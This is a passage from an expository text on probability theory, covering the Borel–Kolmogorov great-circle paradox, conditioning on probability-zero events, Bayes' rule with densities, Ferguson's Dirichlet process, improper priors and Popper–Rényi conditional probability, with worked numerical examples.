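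But suppose we learn the point's longitude more and more precisely. The area of a sphere between two parallels of latitude is proportional to the distance between their planes, so the zone from 30 degrees south to 30 degrees north covers sin 30°, or half, of the surface. It also covers half of any wedge between two meridians, however thin. The probability therefore stays at 1/2 as the wedge narrows to a single meridian. The great circle consists of two opposite meridians, so its probability is also 1/2.

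Datta (2026) gives the density that leads to each answer. Along a meridian, the density at latitude φ is (cos φ)/2, which is highest at the equator. Along the equator, the density at every longitude is 1/(2π). Yet we can turn the globe so that any meridian circle becomes the equator.

The densities differ because a wedge narrows toward the poles, while a band that extends one kilometer to each side of the great circle has the same width all the way round. One degree of longitude spans about 111 kilometers at the equator, 56 kilometers at 60 degrees north, and zero at the poles.

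| How we approach the circle | Within 30° of the equator | Within 30° of a pole |
|---|---|---|
| Thin wedges between meridians | 0.500 | 0.134 |
| Thin band of even width | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Suppose a meteorite has landed at a random place. One observer has an instrument that measures longitude, and another flies along the great circle with a detector that registers anything within a kilometer. As their equipment improves, both come closer to learning that the meteorite landed on the circle, but the observer measuring longitude should give the equatorial zone a probability of 1/2, and the one flying along the circle should give it 1/3.

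The answer 1/3 can't be right for every longitude. The overall probability that the meteorite landed in the equatorial zone is the average of the probabilities given each longitude. If these were all 1/3, the overall probability would be 1/3 too, but it is 1/2 because the zone covers half the globe. Easwaran uses the name conglomerability for the requirement that, when the possible observations divide up all the cases, an event's overall probability can't be lower than all its conditional probabilities or higher than all of them.

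### Kolmogorov's answer and Jaynes's

The problem goes back to Bertrand and to the French mathematician Émile Borel. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Kolmogorov concluded from it that we cannot condition on an isolated hypothesis of probability zero. A great circle has a conditional distribution only as a member of a family of sets that divides up the sphere. The probability is 1/2 if we treat the circle as one of those through the two poles, and 1/3 if we treat it as the equator of a globe turned on its side, where it belongs to a family of parallels.

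Kolmogorov defined conditional probability by a condition on averages. Let u be the measured quantity, such as longitude. For every event B and every set A of values of u,

P(B and u is in A) = ∫_A P(B|u) dP(u).

The right-hand side averages the conditional probabilities over the values in A, weighted by how probable those values are. This is the theorem on total probability with an integral in place of the sum. The condition fixes P(B|u) for almost every u, but not for each one, since we could change its value at a single longitude without affecting any average. If the probabilities come from a continuous density, we can fix the remaining values by requiring continuity, but Easwaran doubts that such a density always exists.

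In *Probability Theory* (2003), Jaynes calls a paradox of this kind "simply an error out of control". He considers "given that the point is on this circle" incomplete until we specify which events of positive probability shrink to the circle. The ordinary rule then gives the answer as a limit, which is 1/2 for wedges and 1/3 for bands of even width, as in Kolmogorov's account.

Kolmogorov's definition requires a family but no limit, and an example that the French mathematician Paul Lévy published in 1959 shows the danger of omitting the limit. A number X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. We put two numbers in the same class if they differ by a rational number, and we learn that X is in the class of π/4. Under Kolmogorov's definition, X is still uniformly distributed. But every class is countable, so this distribution gives probability zero to the class that we know contains X. Borel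 had required that events of positive probability approximate the family, which rules out these classes.

The same ambiguity arises in other problems. Suppose two independent measurement errors, X and Y, follow the standard normal curve, and we learn that they are equal. If we learned it because their difference was nearly 0, the probability that X is more than 1 away from zero is 0.157. If we learned it because their ratio was nearly 1, the probability is 0.368. It is higher because a ratio within 1% of 1 allows a larger gap between large errors than between small ones.

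The statisticians Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld found this unacceptable. They wrote in 1986 that a statistician who learns that two quantities are equal must be able to determine the resulting distribution from that fact. Easwaran replies with a puzzle about three prisoners, two of whom will die in the morning. Prisoner 3 asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names prisoner 1. Prisoner 3's probability of survival is still 1/3, not 1/2 as it may seem. If prisoner 3 is the survivor, the guard could have named either of the others, so the likelihood of his naming prisoner 1 is 1/2. If prisoner 2 is the survivor, the guard had to name prisoner 1, so the likelihood is 1. With equal priors, the products are 1/6 and 1/3, which give prisoner 3 a probability of 1/3.

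"Prisoner 1 will die" therefore does not adequately describe the evidence, even when all the probabilities are positive. We also need to know what else the guard might have said. Shafer made a similar objection to Bayes's tickets, and it makes dependence on a family of events look less strange.

Others would prefer one answer for each set. Bungert and Wacker (2020), in *The lion in the attic*, propose a standard choice based on Hausdorff measure, which for a curve is its length. On the great circle this gives 1/3. This removes the ambiguity, but the answer is wrong for the observer who measures longitude. If the two unknowns are a temperature and a pressure, the relative lengths of two parts of a curve also depend on the units.

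*A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) points out that the paradox doesn't arise in ordinary statistics, where one conditions on the value of a measured variable. Small intervals around that value then provide the limit.

### The general form with densities

Suppose an instrument's reading is between 0 and 1. Under hypothesis A every value is equally probable, so the density is 1, and under hypothesis B the density at x is 2x. The reading is 0.75. A reading between 0.745 and 0.755 has probability 0.010 under A and 0.015 under B, and the ratio stays at 2 to 3 if we narrow the interval around 0.75. We can therefore use the densities at 0.75, which are 1 and 1.5, as likelihoods. With equal priors, the posteriors are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B.

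The most general standard form of the rule extends this to any set of hypotheses. For a set A of hypotheses and an observation x,

P(A|x) = ∫_A p(x|θ) dΠ(θ) / ∫ p(x|θ) dΠ(θ).

Here θ is a hypothesis, and Π is the prior, which gives a probability to each set of hypotheses. The notation dΠ(θ) means that we average over the hypotheses according to the prior. The likelihood p(x|θ) is the density of the observation under θ with respect to a measure ν. A measure assigns sizes to sets so that the sizes of separate sets add up, as with length, area, or the number of members. We find the probability of a set of observations under θ by integrating the density over that set with respect to ν.

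All the hypotheses must have densities with respect to the same ν. This ν must also be σ-finite, meaning that we can cut the space of observations into a list of pieces, each of finite size. *On the computability of conditional probability* (2010) uses the standard term "dominated" for a set of hypotheses with such a measure, and notes that most familiar families of distributions are dominated, including the normal curves.

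For the three urns, ν counts results, so the density of "white" is its probability. The prior assigns probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to the three hypotheses, and the integral becomes a sum. For the births in Paris, ν again counts results, but the prior has a density f, so dΠ(θ) becomes f(u)du. For the instrument reading, ν is length. Measuring the reading on another scale, such as its square, would multiply the densities under A and B by the same factor, which cancels. The choice of scale for an observation therefore doesn't affect the posterior, unlike the choice of scale for a uniform prior.

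Kujala (2011), in *A Remark on the Assumptions of Bayes' Theorem*, shows that the formula is valid exactly when the actual model meets one condition. Every set of hypothesis–observation pairs that would have probability zero if the hypothesis and observation were drawn independently must also have probability zero under the actual model. This condition holds whenever the number of hypotheses or of possible observations is finite or countable.

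Reweighting the prior by a likelihood fails for an instrument that has no error. Suppose the unknown θ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the reading x always equals θ. The pairs (θ, x) then lie on the diagonal of the unit square, and that diagonal has area zero. Each hypothesis puts all its probability on a different point, but a σ-finite measure can give positive size to only countably many points, so no such measure can supply densities for all the hypotheses. The posterior puts probability 1 on θ = x. Reweighting can't produce it, because the prior gives each single value probability zero and no likelihood can raise that to 1.

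Kujala also considers learning θ one binary digit at a time. After ten digits, the formula correctly gives a uniform distribution over an interval of length 1/1,024. It works after any finite number of digits and fails only for the complete, infinite sequence.

### Ferguson's unknown distribution

The formula also does not cover a problem that statisticians face. Someone predicting how long he will wait for a bus may not know even the general shape of the distribution of waits. His hypotheses are then all the probability distributions on, say, 0 to 20 minutes, including one that makes a wait of exactly 5 minutes certain, one that makes exactly 5.1 minutes certain, and so on. As with the perfect instrument, these distributions have no common measure. *Probabilistic morphisms and Bayesian nonparametrics* (2019) makes this point about continuous spaces in general.

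Ferguson (1973), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems*, wanted a prior that covers a very wide range of distributions but still leads to a manageable posterior. His solution, the Dirichlet process, starts from a best guess G at the unknown distribution and a positive number M, which measures confidence in the guess. If we divide the range of waits into k parts, let aᵢ be M times the probability that G gives to part i. The unknown probabilities y₁, …, yₖ of the parts then have a joint density proportional to

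y₁^(a₁−1) × … × yₖ^(aₖ−1).

This is called a Dirichlet distribution. The same must hold for every way of dividing the range, and Ferguson proved that these requirements are consistent with one another.

He also proved that the posterior is another Dirichlet process. We start with MG, a total weight of M spread out according to the guess, and add a weight of 1 at the exact position of each observation. The predictive probability that the next observation falls in a set A is therefore

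[M × G(A) + number of observations in A] / (M + n).

This is the formula of W. E. Johnson and Carnap, with M in place of λ and G(A) in place of 1/k.

Suppose the passenger's guess is uniform from 0 to 20 minutes and M is 4. He then waits 2.3, 4.1, 5.8, 6.2, 9.0 and 14.5 minutes on six days. Before these waits, his probability of a wait under 10 minutes was 1/2. Five of the six were that short, so his probability is now (2 + 5)/10, or 0.7. The posterior density for the long-run share of such waits is proportional to y⁶(1−y)², so the share has a 91% probability of being above one half.

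No reweighting of the prior could produce this posterior. The passenger was certain beforehand that the unknown distribution gave zero probability to a wait of exactly 6.2 minutes, but he is now certain that it gives that wait a positive probability, and he assigns probability 1/10 to the next wait being exactly 6.2 minutes. *A Short Note on Almost Sure Convergence of Bayes Factors* (2017) notes that the posterior is well defined even though we can't write it as prior times likelihood. Ferguson's proof instead uses Kolmogorov's condition, showing that averaging the proposed posterior over the possible observations gives back the correct joint probabilities.

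The passenger also gives a probability of 6/10 to an exact repeat of some earlier wait, which is absurd for a continuous quantity. This happens because a Dirichlet process always produces distributions that put all their probability on a list of separate values. Ferguson acknowledged this drawback. If we used this prior as the alternative to a uniform distribution, we would reject the uniform distribution only when two observations were exactly equal, no matter how unevenly the observations were spread. The repeats do no harm when we estimate the share of waits under 10 minutes.

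### Priors with an infinite total

A surveyor who knows nothing about a position μ on a line might give equal weight to equal intervals along the whole line. The total weight is infinite, so this is an improper prior. We can still multiply it by a likelihood. If a reading x has a normal error with standard deviation 1, the product is proportional to the normal curve centered at x, which has a finite area. Dividing by that area gives a proper posterior.

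If the variance v of the error is also unknown, statisticians often use a weight of 1/v. Easwaran writes that any single reading then gives a proper posterior, but this is a mistake. After one reading, integrating over μ leaves the integral of 1/v from zero to infinity, which is infinite. Two different readings do give a proper posterior, and the posterior probability that μ lies between them is exactly 1/2. This agrees with a direct calculation, since each reading is equally likely to be too high or too low, so in half of all cases one is too high and the other too low.

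With Jaynes's weight for an unknown chance x, 1/[x(1−x)], the probability of another success equals the observed share of successes once there has been at least one success and one failure. If there have been only successes, the total weight is still infinite, because the interval from 0.9 to 0.99 contributes nearly as much as the interval from 0.99 to 0.999, and so on for infinitely many intervals.

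We could avoid the infinity by cutting off the extreme chances, but then the cutoff determines the answer.

| Range of chances allowed | Probability of another success after one success |
|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.856 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁶ | 0.928 |
| 10⁻¹² to 1 − 10⁻¹² | 0.964 |

A finite total doesn't remove every difficulty. Suppose that two people each pick a whole number from 1 upward, independently, and we give every number equal weight. If we learn that the first person picked 7, we should be certain that the second person's number is greater, because only seven numbers are 7 or less and infinitely many are greater. But if we had learned the second person's number instead, whatever it was, we would have been certain that the first person's was greater.

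This violates conglomerability, and it makes bets unsafe. Suppose a ticket pays £24 if the second number is greater, and we value it at £12. An opponent can buy it from us for £12, show us the first number, and sell it back to us for £24. At any other starting price, he can make a similar profit by showing us one of the two numbers.

With a proper prior, the trouble disappears. If the numbers go up to only a million, a first number of 7 still makes it almost certain that the second is greater. But the improper prior gives a probability within one percentage point of the correct one only when the first number is 10,000 or less, which happens with probability 1%. The surveyor's improper prior is much safer. If μ is uniform from −1,000 to 1,000, the improper prior gives nearly the right posterior unless μ is within a few units of an end, which is improbable. An improper prior is a good shortcut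 when it gives about the same posterior as some reasonable proper prior for nearly all the data we might get.

### Conditional probability as the basic notion

The surveyor has no unconditional probability that μ is between 0 and 1, but given that it is between 0 and 10, the probability is 1/10. In 1955 the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi built a theory on such cases, taking conditional probabilities as basic and not requiring unconditional ones to exist. His theory gives improper priors a clear meaning, but its final version gives no probabilities conditional on events like the great circle, because it requires every condition to have a positive probability given any larger one.

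The philosopher Karl Popper also took conditional probability as basic, and unlike Rényi's final theory, his system covers conditions of probability zero. He adopted the product rule as an axiom:

P(A and B|C) = P(A|B and C) × P(B|C).

When P(B|C) is zero, the axiom reduces to 0 = 0 and places no limit on P(A|B and C), which can still have a value. The mathematician John Kemeny showed that, for a finite set of basic statements, Popper's systems consist of ordered layers of probability distributions. We use the first distribution that gives the condition a nonzero probability. For the globe, we could use area for regions, length for curves, and counting for finite sets of points. Conditioning on the great circle then gives 1/3, however we learned of it.

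Hájek's argument supports this approach because the approach gives a value where the ratio gives none. But we have to choose the extra values as further priors. In the simplest case, if B has probability zero, any value of P(A|B) from 0 to 1 is consistent with all the unconditional probabilities.

In general, we can't write down a system of conditional probabilities that covers every possible condition. Lester Dubins proved in 1975 that we can always extend a probability function to such a system, but his proof relies on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain selections exist without providing a way to make them.

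The most serious drawback is the failure of conglomerability. Suppose an observer takes probability to be proportional to length along every meridian. Before he measures the meteorite's longitude, he values a ticket that pays £24 if it landed in the equatorial zone at £12. After the measurement he will value the ticket at £8, whatever the longitude is. An opponent can therefore sell him the ticket before the measurement and buy it back afterward for a sure profit of £4. For this reason, among others, Easwaran prefers Kolmogorov's approach, in which the observer's instrument determines the family of events and he still values the ticket at £12 after the measurement.
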